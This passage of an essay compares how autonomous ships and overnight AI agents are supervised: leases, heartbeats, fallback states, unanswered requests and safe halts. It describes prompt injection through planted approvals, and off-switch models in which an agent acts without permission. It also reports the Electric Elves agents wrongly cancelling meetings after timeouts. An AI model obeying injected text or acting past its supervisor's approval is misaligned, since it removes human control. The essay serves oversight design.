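A program outside the agent has to track the time and enforce the limit, because the agent can lose track of a deadline just as it can lose track of a prohibition. The agent also shouldn't be able to renew its own lease, just as an officer on watch can't change the interval of the bridge alarm. Renewal can't be automatic either, because if a supervisor has a script renew every lease, the agent will keep running when the supervisor is silent.

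Leases can waste working time. If the supervisor sleeps for eight hours and all the agent's permissions lapse after five, the agent does nothing for three hours. If it had kept working, an agent that goes wrong once in 40 hours would have had about a 7% chance of a new error in that time. Most people would probably accept that risk and grant a longer lease for edits to a separate copy of the code, but they might not for spending or changes to a live website.

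A lease can also end at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving a database. The Seaglider's designers dealt with this by having the glider check the time only at the surface. Its operators can set a date after which it must stop diving, but it finishes the current dive first. With dives of 5½ hours, it could overrun the date by nearly that long. An agent whose permission is checked only between steps could also overrun by hours if one of its steps takes all night.

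### How people check on agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the few large studies of how people supervise agents at work. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its programming agent, and from its public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. The data included samples of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls from the public interface.

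Most contact in Claude Code was frequent. The median turn, which ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then declined somewhat. Turn length didn't jump when new models were released, so Anthropic thinks that habits, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to the rise.

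Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

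That explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. More interruptions also don't show that people stepped in at the right moments. And a user can interrupt only while present, so we can't infer much from the results about what happens when someone turns on automatic approval and goes to bed.

Claude also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Other reasons included clarifying vague or incomplete requests (13%), asking for passwords or other access (12%), and getting approval before an action (11%). An agent can therefore start many of the check-ins itself, but these figures don't measure how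 often it should have asked and didn't. HiL-Bench measured that, with less encouraging results.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, a run of 1,000 tool calls would require about eight approvals, few enough for one person to read properly. Having to approve all 1,000 would mostly train the supervisor to approve without reading. Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in requiring fewer approvals, but the figure supports its position.

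Claude made all of these classifications, and in Anthropic's checks, some wrongly indicated human involvement. Anthropic also couldn't link separate tool calls from other companies' agents into whole runs. A call that looks harmless may complete a harmful sequence, so the true share of actions that deserve approval could well be higher than 0.8%.

### A message for someone who reads it later

Faas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of AI oversight by when they happen. In synchronous oversight, people watch the system work and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, people review its work periodically, for example by reading logs. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits beforehand or between runs. An overnight run rules out synchronous oversight, so the limits and the agent's messages have to be good enough for the other two to work.

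In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system that let people guide research agents asynchronously through runs of more than 30 hours. After every action, the agent sends its full action history, its latest reasoning, the result and the time. The supervisor's screen shows this history, which is searchable by keyword, along with each terminal's output, recent file changes and past web searches. The supervisor can write at any time, but the system holds the message until the agent finishes its current action. It then marks the message as coming from a real user so the agent doesn't confuse it with other text.

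Whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, it also sends the summary to the supervisor, who can check whether prohibitions such as "don't contact customers" are still in it and restore any that are missing.

Fu and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5 on the guided runs, and it scored 28% higher on research tasks than a version trained without human guidance. Occasional advice therefore made the runs better training material, but they didn't measure whether the supervisors caught dangerous mistakes. A complete history doesn't make a good check-in message, because after eight hours it may be too long to read, and someone who has just woken up needs to know which part to look at.

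A delayed reader also can't assume that the situation is still as the message describes it. The message therefore needs the time of writing, what the agent has done since and what it will do if no answer comes. Suppose the agent that is replacing a payment library runs into a problem during the night. It could write:

> It is 02:10, and I am on step 4 of 7 in the plan approved at 18:05. Unlike the old library, the new one can't refund payments older than 180 days; I have attached the failed test and the library's documentation. I recommend keeping the old library for these refunds, which would take about one extra hour of work and be easy to reverse. The alternative is to stop supporting them, which would simplify the code, but 212 customers asked for such refunds last year. I haven't changed the refund code, and I am continuing with step 5, which doesn't depend on this decision. If I have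 no answer by 09:00, I will leave refunds as they are and end the run after step 7. I am currently limited to the payment folder and its tests, can spend $40 on computing, of which I have spent $13, and can't add new outside packages. I have kept the old log format, as you requested at 17:50, and attached a comparison.

The attachments should come from the test program and the payment system wherever possible, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also describe its work wrongly. The list of limits should be the version the agent is using, so that the supervisor has a chance to notice a missing rule before the agent breaks it.

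Faas and colleagues give a reason to include the last line, which reports what happened to an earlier request. For three months, they followed eight university tutors who reviewed logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, because the lecturer used them to update the assistant only once. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples gave the tutors a sense of community, but no change to the interface removed their doubt about whether the comments mattered.

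The study had a small and rather unusual sample of eight tutors reading student chats, and it didn't measure how many errors they missed. Still, someone who reads an agent's reports every morning could easily have the same doubt. If their corrections seem to have no effect, they have little reason to keep writing them, and may eventually stop reading closely too.

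## Lost contact and unanswered requests

A supervisor's silence has at least three possible explanations: the link is down, the supervisor is away, or the supervisor has read the latest report and seen no reason to reply. In the last case the machine should carry on, but in the other two there may be nobody who can correct it. A ship or an agent needs a way to tell these cases apart, and a rule for what to do when it can't.

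### What a heartbeat shows

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running and that the link works. If several in a row fail to arrive, the receiving program treats contact as lost. Both ends need to send heartbeats because a link can fail in only one direction. A ship with a broken transmitter may still receive everything the shore centre sends. The ship can detect the fault if each heartbeat from shore includes the number of the last heartbeat received from the ship.

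A heartbeat shows only that the link is working, since a supervisor's laptop can keep sending one every minute in an empty room. If a request goes unanswered while heartbeats continue, the agent can rule out a dead link but can't tell whether the supervisor is absent or satisfied. The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to promise to answer every request, even if only with "no objection", so that silence never counts as approval.

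### How many misses to allow

Suppose a ship sends one heartbeat a minute and the link loses 5% of them, each independently of the others. If the shore centre raises an alarm after every missed heartbeat, it will have a false alarm about every 20 minutes. It can wait for several misses in a row, but then it also learns later about a real loss of contact. With *p* for the chance of losing one heartbeat, the average number of heartbeats until *k* losses in a row is

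(1/*p*^*k* − 1) / (1 − *p*)

| Misses before the alarm | Longest delay after the link fails | Average time until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 7 hours |
| 3 | 3 minutes | 6 days |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| 5 | 5 minutes | 6 years |

Waiting for four misses instead of three delays the alarm by one minute, in which a ship at 18 knots travels 0.3 nautical miles, and makes false alarms 20 times rarer. The extra minute is more useful to a centre with many ships. A centre with 20 ships would get a false alarm about every seven hours if it waited for only three misses.

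Message losses on real links are correlated, because bad weather, broken equipment or a cyberattack can block many heartbeats in a row. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) lists cyberattacks among the causes of lost contact.

Suppose the link still loses 5% of all heartbeats, but in complete outages that last ten minutes on average and begin about every 200 minutes. If an outage is equally likely to end at any minute, an alarm after three misses goes off about every four hours, and one after four misses about every four and a half. The fourth miss now achieves almost nothing. To get back to one alarm in six days, the centre would have to wait for 37 misses. (These alarms aren't strictly false, because contact really is lost for a while, but the link recovers without anyone's help.)

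Allowing more missed messages before declaring contact lost prevents false alarms from single lost messages, but not from outages. When messages are lost in bursts, the time limit should depend mainly on how long the ship can safely go without a supervisor.

Outages can also affect many machines at once. A storm may cut off every ship in the area just when navigation is hardest, and a failure at a model provider can stop all of a company's agents. If every ship loses contact in the same minute, the fault is probably ashore. Under the MASS Code, an abnormal situation that involves more than one ship should count as an alarm.

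### What the Code requires of the link

Under the connectivity chapter of the IMO's Code, the operator monitors the link against the requirements for the current phase of the voyage. The chapter sets no fixed time after which contact counts as lost, so five minutes of silence might be a failure in harbour but normal in mid-ocean.

A link can also fall short of its requirements even when every heartbeat arrives, because a connection that can carry a small heartbeat message may be far too weak for video. Operators should therefore prepare measures for poor performance as well as disconnection, and the engines and electrical systems should tolerate either.

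If heartbeats have the lowest priority on a link, the link will look dead when it is busy, but if they have the highest, it will look healthy even when it can carry nothing else. An operator could give collision alarms and commands the highest priority and monitor whether those get through.

How much contact an agent needs also depends on its work, as in the earlier table of permissions for present, absent and unreachable supervisors. Agents' messages need priorities too, usually because the supervisor's attention is limited. A request for approval should appear above 30 progress reports, or the supervisor may never get to it.

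### A shore centre that nobody can trust

A working link is dangerous if the wrong person is using it. Under the Code, data should come only from authorised and authenticated sources, and a ship's security plan should cover a break-in at its remote operations centre:

1. The operator has means to detect the breach early.
2. A separate mechanism cuts off the centre's communication and control. It has to be separate because an intruder may have taken over the ordinary one.
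3. The ship enters a fallback state, or another control location takes over, possibly on the ship itself.
4. The centre gets its connection back only after somebody has verified that it is secure.

After an ordinary disconnection, such as one during a thunderstorm, a ship should enter a fallback state only "when necessary". If it loses contact after a security incident, such as a suspicious login, it should always enter a fallback state and remain there until secure communication and control return.

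Agents most often face this problem when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source. They read web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written, and one of these may contain a sentence such as "The supervisor has approved the deletion." Security researchers call this prompt injection. A ship receives commands and radar data as different kinds of signal, but a language model receives orders and data as text and can mistake one for the other.

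Fu and colleagues built a system for research agents that labels messages from real users. The labels help only if the model follows them. For serious actions, a program outside the model should check that the supervisor has given approval through a separate login.

A stolen supervisor account is more like a compromised shore centre, because its orders pass every check. A colleague should be able to cut the account off. The agent should then stop or take orders from someone else until the account's owner has proved their identity in another way, such as by phone.

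Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar exception. The company asks Claude to accept human correction, but this doesn't mean obeying whoever has gained control of the model's weights or training.

Such exceptions are risky because an agent that wrongly takes its supervisor for an impostor may ignore legitimate orders. Under the Code, a ship that loses contact with its centre enters a fallback state or passes to another controller instead of simply continuing its voyage. If an agent also stops when it doubts its instructions, a false suspicion mostly causes delay.

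### Orders that arrive too late

An authentic order can be wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose an operator tells a ship to turn to starboard and pass behind a ferry, just as the link fails. Communication software often stores undelivered messages and resends them later. If this one arrives after five minutes, the ship, travelling at 18 knots, will have moved 1.5 nautical miles, and the turn may take it towards another vessel.

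Under the Code, operators should be able to send timely commands, but the Code sets no limit on how old a command may be. An operator could number each command and give it an expiry time. The ship would then reject any command that has expired or that arrives after a newer one.

Agents can face much longer delays. Suppose an agent asks at 11 p.m. whether it may delete 40 duplicate customer records, and the supervisor approves at 7 a.m. If the agent adds 15 records to the list overnight, the approval shouldn't cover them, because the supervisor never saw them. A program can enforce this by storing the exact list with the request. It should also check that none of the 40 records has changed, since a customer may have used one of the accounts overnight.

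The supervisor's information also goes out of date when contact is lost. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's decision-making software ashore, with the same inputs. When the link fails, the copy continues from the last data received and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. Porathe expects the copy to go out of date soon, but it could help during a short outage.

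This would work less well for an agent, because two runs of the same model on the same text often choose different actions, and the copy wouldn't have the results of any tools the agent had used since losing contact.

### After a request goes unanswered

If no one answers an agent's request, the agent can act without permission, drop the action or keep waiting. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) count this choice among the challenges for today's agents, but note that researchers studied it long before language models.

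*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes the Electric Elves, an older system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had an agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals. In an early version, when Friday passed a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

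The researchers then had each Friday decide by itself after five minutes without a reply. This worked better overall but led to some dramatic failures. After one timeout, a Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

In the final design, a Friday could ask its user about a meeting, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if there was no reply, and decide later. It chose among such sequences by weighing how likely a reply was at each moment, how good the user's decision and its own would probably be, how much the wait would inconvenience everyone else, and how much disruption a postponement would cause. The last factor matters because postponements add up. An earlier Friday had put off one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

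An agent can often postpone a decision more easily than a ship can. For example, an agent replacing a payment library can keep the old one for refunds until someone decides, which leaves both options open.

### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would let a person switch it off, but the model can also be used to calculate the value of waiting. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either permit it or switch the robot off.

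The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. A rational human permits the action only if *U* isn't negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero, and its advantage over the robot's best alternative is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

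Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. An informed supervisor would approve the action when it is good and refuse it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that the supervisor prevents.

In the original game, waiting carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, drop this assumption and imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. When answers carry a penalty, the best policy is to skip some questions. They also give the human a third reply, "wait", because someone who rejects one action doesn't necessarily want to switch the robot off.

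In the example, waiting is the better choice as long as the loss from the delay is less than 6. If each hour of delay adds a loss of 1 and the supervisor gets up at seven, the agent should wait for an answer to a request it makes at four in the morning (a loss of 3), but not to one it makes at eleven in the evening (a loss of 8). A timeout should therefore depend on when the supervisor is likely to answer. The Fridays allowed five minutes at any time of day.

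This calculation depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. If the true chance of success is 0.7 instead of 0.8, acting is worth −2, while waiting is still worth 7 before any loss from delay is subtracted. A slightly overconfident agent would therefore act when it should have waited or dropped the action. For serious actions, it is safer for people to set the default in advance than for the agent to calculate it at night.

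The game also treats doing nothing as harmless. That is often true for an agent, which can leave a duplicate record in place for another day, but a ship keeps moving while its software waits for an answer. Porathe therefore suggests that the software could start carrying out its preferred solution without waiting for the operator, who can still overrule it.

### Supervisors who lack information or never reply

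Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes. Their extreme case is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the supervisor in the example above gives the right answer with probability *q*, waiting is worth

8*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 6

This is more than 2 only if *q* is above 57%, even when the delay does no harm. In the paper's model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That may be too optimistic about someone hurrying through 40 requests.

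Even a careful supervisor may lack facts that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has a deletion program that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

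| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide knowing only the computer's version. On version 1.0, approving has an average payoff of −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it has an average payoff of +2, so the user approves. Always asking therefore has an average payoff of 1 overall.

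The user and the assistant do better if the assistant asks only about the 2.0 program and runs the 1.0 program without asking, which gives an average value of (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. So the best policy can include acting without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational and answering is no burden.

The problem disappears if the assistant identifies the program in its request. The user can then approve only the combinations that work, which is worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is one of the best policies.

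This is a good reason to attach evidence to a request, but the effects of smaller improvements in communication are less predictable. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant should ask less often when the human is better informed or when the assistant has one more message to choose from. An agent that has worked for eight hours can't pass on everything it has seen, so improvements in communication with its supervisor will usually be of this smaller, less predictable kind.

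The models also leave out the possibility that no answer comes. Suppose an answer comes in time with probability *r* and waiting lowers the payoff by 1. If the agent drops the action when there is no answer, waiting is worth 8*r* − 1, which is better than acting at once (worth 2) if *r* is above 3/8. If the agent acts when there is no answer, waiting is worth 8*r* + 2(1 − *r*) − 1, which is better than acting at once if *r* is above 1/6. Acting is the better default here only because the action has a positive average value even without permission. If that value were negative, the agent should drop the action when no answer comes.

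A supervisor might also say, "Go ahead unless you hear from me." How much the agent can infer from silence then depends on how likely the supervisor is to have read the request. Suppose that chance is one half, and a supervisor who reads the request always objects to a bad action. Silence then raises the probability that the action is good from 80% to 89%, and the value of acting from 2 to about 5.6. If the chance of reading is one in ten, the value rises only to about 2.7, and if the supervisor is certainly asleep, it stays at 2.

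A late reply may still be useful if the request is on record. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that an agent's software track outstanding commitments as well as the state of the work. A supervisor who replies late could then see which requests the agent dropped, which it acted on and which are still open.

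## Stopping safely

If nobody answers and a machine can't go on as before, stopping can cause problems of its own, so somebody has to plan the stop as carefully as the work. A large ship may need a mile or more to stop, and it may then lie in the path of other ships. An agent that stops between two steps can leave a company's data in a worse condition than if it had finished the job or never begun.

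### What a fallback has to provide

The IMO defines both a fallback state, which a ship enters when it can't stay inside its envelope, and a "fallback response", the actions and procedures that take the ship into that state, keep it safe there and eventually bring it back out. If a ship anchors because its radar has failed in fog, lying at anchor is the fallback state. The response includes slowing down, reaching water shallow enough to anchor in, checking that the anchor holds and deciding when to raise it.

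Under the Code, designers should define each response in advance and in a testable form. They should also assess the risk of each fallback state and show that it keeps the situation from getting worse. The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains there, so that an operator who comes on shift later will also know.

A ship can have several fallback states, and if the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent state should be available at all times during normal operation. Two fallbacks that each fail once in 50 attempts will both fail together once in 2,500 attempts if their failures are independent, but about once in 100 if half of each one's failures come from the same blackouts. Designers should therefore plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as for single failures.

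If the ship can't stay in its fallback state either, its contingency plans apply. The Code covers these plans in one sentence and doesn't specify what they should contain. If the anchor drags, the plan might be to call a tug and warn nearby ships. For an agent, it might be to have an engineer restore the database from a backup.

A stopped system still needs to recover, which is easy to neglect because a stop looks like the end of the problem. Rødseth and Wennersberg expect that a ship in a fallback state will most likely need people to restore its functions or salvage it. A fallback designed so that nobody has to get up at night only postpones this work until morning, which is fine as long as the state stays safe until then.

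### Why the risk need not be minimal

Car engineers often call their equivalent of a fallback state a "minimal risk condition". The ISO vocabulary for autonomous ships uses "fallback" instead. Rødseth and Wennersberg explain that a fallback state must not lead to an intolerable risk, but its risk generally isn't the lowest possible.

Requiring "minimal" risk can be too strict. Suppose the authorities accept any chance of a serious accident below 1 in 10,000, and a ship's chance is 1 in 50,000 if it anchors and 1 in 40,000 if it slows down. Both options are acceptable, so the ship needn't spend time working out which is better. The requirement can also be too lenient. In a storm off a rocky coast, the chance might be 1 in 20 if the ship anchors and 1 in 10 if it slows down. Anchoring would then be the minimal risk, but nobody should have approved a voyage that could leave the ship with only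 those two options.

The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "intolerable". The Code defines it only as neither negligible nor tolerable, so somebody has to set the limit before departure. For an agent that works on a company's payment system, the supervisor might decide that a halt is tolerable if no customer loses money and one engineer can repair everything in a morning.

Rødseth and Wennersberg also distinguish a fallback from a planned handover. If the automation calls an operator at a point where the design provides for a handover, the ship is still inside its operating envelope. By the same reasoning, when an agent stops to ask a question it was supposed to ask, the pause shouldn't count as a failure.

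### Where a ship can wait

An autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships under the Code, so they don't have to keep clear of it just because nobody is aboard. If it drifts in a traffic lane, it is a hazard to them even when its computers are working as designed. Whatever a ship in trouble does will be safe in some places and dangerous in others.

| Option | What it requires | Where it may be safe | Where it may be dangerous |
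|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Engine, steering and some view of the surroundings | Fog with little traffic | Strong wind or current, in which a slow ship is hard to steer |
| Hold position | Thrusters strong enough for the wind and current | A sheltered harbour | A traffic lane |
| Anchor | Shallow water, a suitable seabed and gear that works without a crew | An anchorage | A traffic lane, or above cables and pipelines |
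| Return | Engine, navigation and fuel | Open water that the ship has just crossed | A harbour entrance that has since become busy |
| Continue | Engine, navigation and collision avoidance | Mid-ocean after the link fails, or a channel that a stopped ship would block | The approach to a port or a busy strait |

Most cargo ships can't hold a position in the open sea, so they drift if they stop their engines. A ship that drifts at 2 knots towards a coast 6 nautical miles away will reach it in three hours. Drifting may be an acceptable fallback if a tug can arrive within an hour, but not if nobody will read the alarm until morning. A fallback state therefore also needs a response within a limited time, which may be shorter than the supervisor's absence.

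From 2012 to 2015, the European research project MUNIN worked on a concept for an unmanned bulk carrier that included a "fail-to-safe" mode. The ship would first try to solve a problem with its own automation and then call the shore centre. If the automation failed and nobody ashore took over, the ship would follow a strategy that people had set in advance.

This applies when the operator is busy as well as when the link is broken, since a ship could easily call while the operator was dealing with another one. But the project produced only a design and simulations, and no unmanned bulk carrier ever had to use the mode at sea.

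### An abort under the ice

The best-known case of a fallback in the wrong place comes from underwater research. In 2005, researchers sent Autosub2, a 6.7-metre vehicle with no cable or pilot, beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. The National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub* reports that its first mission under the shelf succeeded, but that it became trapped on mission 383. Its beacon gave the team an exact position, but they could not reach it and had to abandon it. *Autosub under ice* (Griffiths, 2005) gives the ice thickness as 200 metres.

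In open water, an underwater vehicle usually aborts a mission by floating to the surface, where its operators can collect it. The emergency timer on the Slocum glider works this way. Under an ice shelf, floating up leaves the vehicle stuck against the ice.

Nobody knows whether this is what happened to Autosub2. The board of inquiry couldn't examine the vehicle, so it estimated how likely each kind of failure was. Strutt's *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (2006) rates an abort command and a loss of power as equally likely. The board put the chance that the fault arose during manufacture or assembly at 52%, compared with 25% for maintenance, 14% for design, 7% for operations and 1% for external factors. It recommended particular attention to electrical connectors. It accepted that the engineers had followed sound practice, but called their lack of formal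 risk assessment procedures a major management weakness.

If an abort command was the cause, a safety device destroyed the vehicle it was supposed to save. A short calculation shows how the same device can be worth having in one place and harmful in another. Let *s* be the chance per mission of a fault from which surfacing would save the vehicle, *f* the chance of a false abort, *V* the value of the vehicle and *d* the loss from an interrupted mission. Per mission, the device is worth

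- in open water: *sV* − *fd*
- far under the ice: −*fV*

because surfacing under the ice saves nothing and a false abort loses the vehicle. With *s* at 2%, *f* at 1% and a vehicle worth 100 interrupted missions, the device gains the equivalent of about two missions in open water and loses the equivalent of one under the ice.

The vehicle therefore needs a different fallback once it has passed under the edge. *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*, in Marine Technology News, describes how vehicles made by ISE can calculate the safest way to abort from parameters that people have set. Deep under unfamiliar ice, the safest way may be to return along the outbound route even if a shorter one exists, presumably because that route is known to be passable. A better abort procedure would have dealt with only one of the two likely causes of Autosub2's loss, because if the vehicle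 lost power, it could not have followed any route out.

### A model that chooses the manoeuvre

It is harder to choose a fallback in advance when the right one depends on what something means. Software can estimate how far away a small flag on a buoy is, but the ship also has to know that this flag means there are divers in the water. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, could choose a manoeuvre for the time between an alarm and the operator's takeover. They designed their system around the 2024 draft of the MASS Code. It works as follows:

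1. After an alarm, a program takes one camera image and marks which parts of it show water.
2. The program draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and keep a margin from everything else.
3. The model receives the image with the numbered paths and chooses one of them, or zero to hold position.
4. The boat follows the path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alarm clears.

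If the model replies too late or in the wrong format, or if no path passes the check, the boat holds its position and the system notifies the shore centre.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, or a sign such as "keep out". They used an image model to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated the options in each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. They also compared the models with simple rules that use only geometry.

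| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the raters' favourites | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |

Even the best model made an unacceptable choice in 13 of the 40 scenes. Its choice was acceptable in the other 27, while holding position was acceptable in 18. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52% to 80% for the model and 31% to 60% for holding position). The model's score is also slightly inflated, because it was the best of about twenty combinations of model and settings tested on the same scenes.

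The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. Another AI model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1. The best averaged 0.87 and took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.83 in under six seconds, so waiting about ten times as long raised the score by only 0.04. Most of the bad descriptions concerned diver's flags and distant swimmers, which the models often mistook for buoys. These models are from 2025, and current ones may well recognise a diver's flag more reliably.

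Christensen and colleagues simulated the boat's path for the ten fires. After a minute, the model's choices had taken the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. If the boat had kept its course, it would have ended up 4.3 metres closer.

They also ran the whole sequence five times on a real boat, with an operator ashore who took over by joystick. It worked each time, but the model took about 30 seconds to choose. In that time, a boat at one knot travels 15 metres and a cargo ship at 18 knots travels about 280. Somebody also raised the alarm by hand, so the runs show that the parts work together, but not that the boat would have noticed the flag by itself.

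### Choosing in advance or on the spot

People can rehearse a fallback chosen in advance, and an operator who hears the alarm knows what the ship will do. But people can only choose fallbacks for situations they have thought of. A model can respond to a situation nobody listed, but testers can only measure how often it chooses well. They can't rehearse the choice it will make in a real incident.

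Christensen and colleagues combine the two by having the model choose only among options that have passed a check. They describe these options as pre-approved, which is a slight stretch because a program draws and checks the paths after the alarm. People have approved the type of manoeuvre and the method of checking but not the path itself, so a strict inspector might not accept it as "predefined" under the Code.

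A bigger problem is that the models ran on their providers' servers. If the boat loses its connection, it may lose both the operator and the model when it needs one of them. Christensen and colleagues suggest smaller models that could run on board. Without an onboard model, the boat holds its position, which the raters found acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes.

So people should still choose the default separately for each part of the voyage. A model can then replace the default with a better option if it produces one in time. This arrangement also seems right for agents. The supervisor decides beforehand what happens at each stage if the agent has to stop, and the agent may choose an alternative only from a short list.

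### A database migration that has to stop

Agents rarely risk a collision, but they too can stop at a bad point in a task. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payment records to a new database overnight. It copies 400,000 records in 400 batches that take 20 seconds each, while a standard tool copies new payments across as they arrive. The agent then switches the company's three servers to the new database, which takes a minute per server, and leaves the old database for the supervisor to delete later. One sub-agent (an agent started and directed by the main agent) copies the records, and another compares the copies with the originals. Customers make 300 payments an hour, even at night.

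The worst place to stop is in the middle of the switch. If the agent freezes at 02:30 with two servers on the new database and one on the old, the servers will have recorded 1,950 payments by the time the supervisor arrives at 09:00. If customers are spread evenly over the servers and the copying tool has also stopped, 1,300 of these payments are only in the new database and 650 are only in the old one. Somebody then has to merge the two databases by hand, which the agent could have prevented by working for one more minute.

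For an ordinary fault, such as a broken test program or an unanswered question, I would rank the agent's options in this order:

1. Finish the current indivisible step.
2. Continue with fewer permissions.
3. Undo the work.
4. Hand over to somebody else.
5. Stop completely.

An indivisible step is one that causes harm if left half done. While the agent is copying, each step consists of copying one batch and takes at most 20 seconds. Databases support this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. During the switch, the step consists of switching all three servers and takes at most three minutes. The supervisor should define these steps in the plan, because an agent that defines them during the run could treat the rest of the night's work as one step.

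After the current batch, the agent can usually keep copying, but without permission to switch servers. Customers still use the old database, so mistakes in the copy don't affect anyone yet, and the supervisor can check the finished copy in the morning. This option is wrong if the agent's own behaviour caused the halt, since an agent that has lost track of its task may damage the copy too.

Before the switch, the agent can easily undo its work by deleting the copy, losing at most 2 hours and 13 minutes of work. After the switch, new payments may exist only in the new database. If the agent changes the servers back 90 minutes later, the old database will be missing 450 payments unless the agent first copies them back. Copying them back is a second migration in the opposite direction, done at night by an agent that has just run into trouble. Within a few minutes, undoing the work has gone from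 a good fallback to a risky one, much as surfacing did for Autosub2.

An agent that hands over to a colleague on call should finish its indivisible step before calling, because the colleague has to understand the situation before taking over. A second agent could start immediately, but it might continue the first one's mistakes, as many models did in Menon and colleagues' experiment when taking over a run that had already drifted.

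A complete stop ends every process and withdraws the agent's access. It is normally the last option because it leaves everything as it is, with nobody to look after it. But it should come first if an intruder controls the agent or the agent is destroying data. Merging 1,950 payments by hand is better than giving an intruder another three minutes with the payment system.

Stopping the main agent may not stop its sub-agents. The one that copies records may continue until morning, and the one that compares them may treat the missing replies as an error and keep retrying. It is safer to block new tasks first, let each sub-agent finish its batch, confirm that it has ended, and stop the main agent last. As a backup, the sub-agents' permissions should expire when the main agent's lease expires.

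### How to test a halt

The Code's requirement that people be able to test a fallback response applies to agents without much change. For the migration, a halt is safe if it passes these tests:

- A test payment through each server arrives in the same database.
- No sub-agent is running, and nothing that the agent started has changed any data in the last ten minutes.
- No scheduled job or automatic restart will set the work going again, and no lock is left on the records that would keep customers from paying.
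- Somebody has worked out how long the system can stay like this. If the disk will be full in two days, that is the deadline.
- An engineer who wasn't involved can tell from the records which batches are complete, and can either continue or undo the work.
- The supervisor or a colleague has confirmed receiving the notice of the halt.

The company can rehearse all this on a copy of the database by halting the agent at random moments. If 50 such halts all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. (With no failures in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) The switch is the dangerous part, but it takes 3 of the run's 136 minutes, so only about one random halt in 50 would fall within it. Testers should also halt the agent between the first server and the second, and between the second and the third.

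### Agents that don't stop

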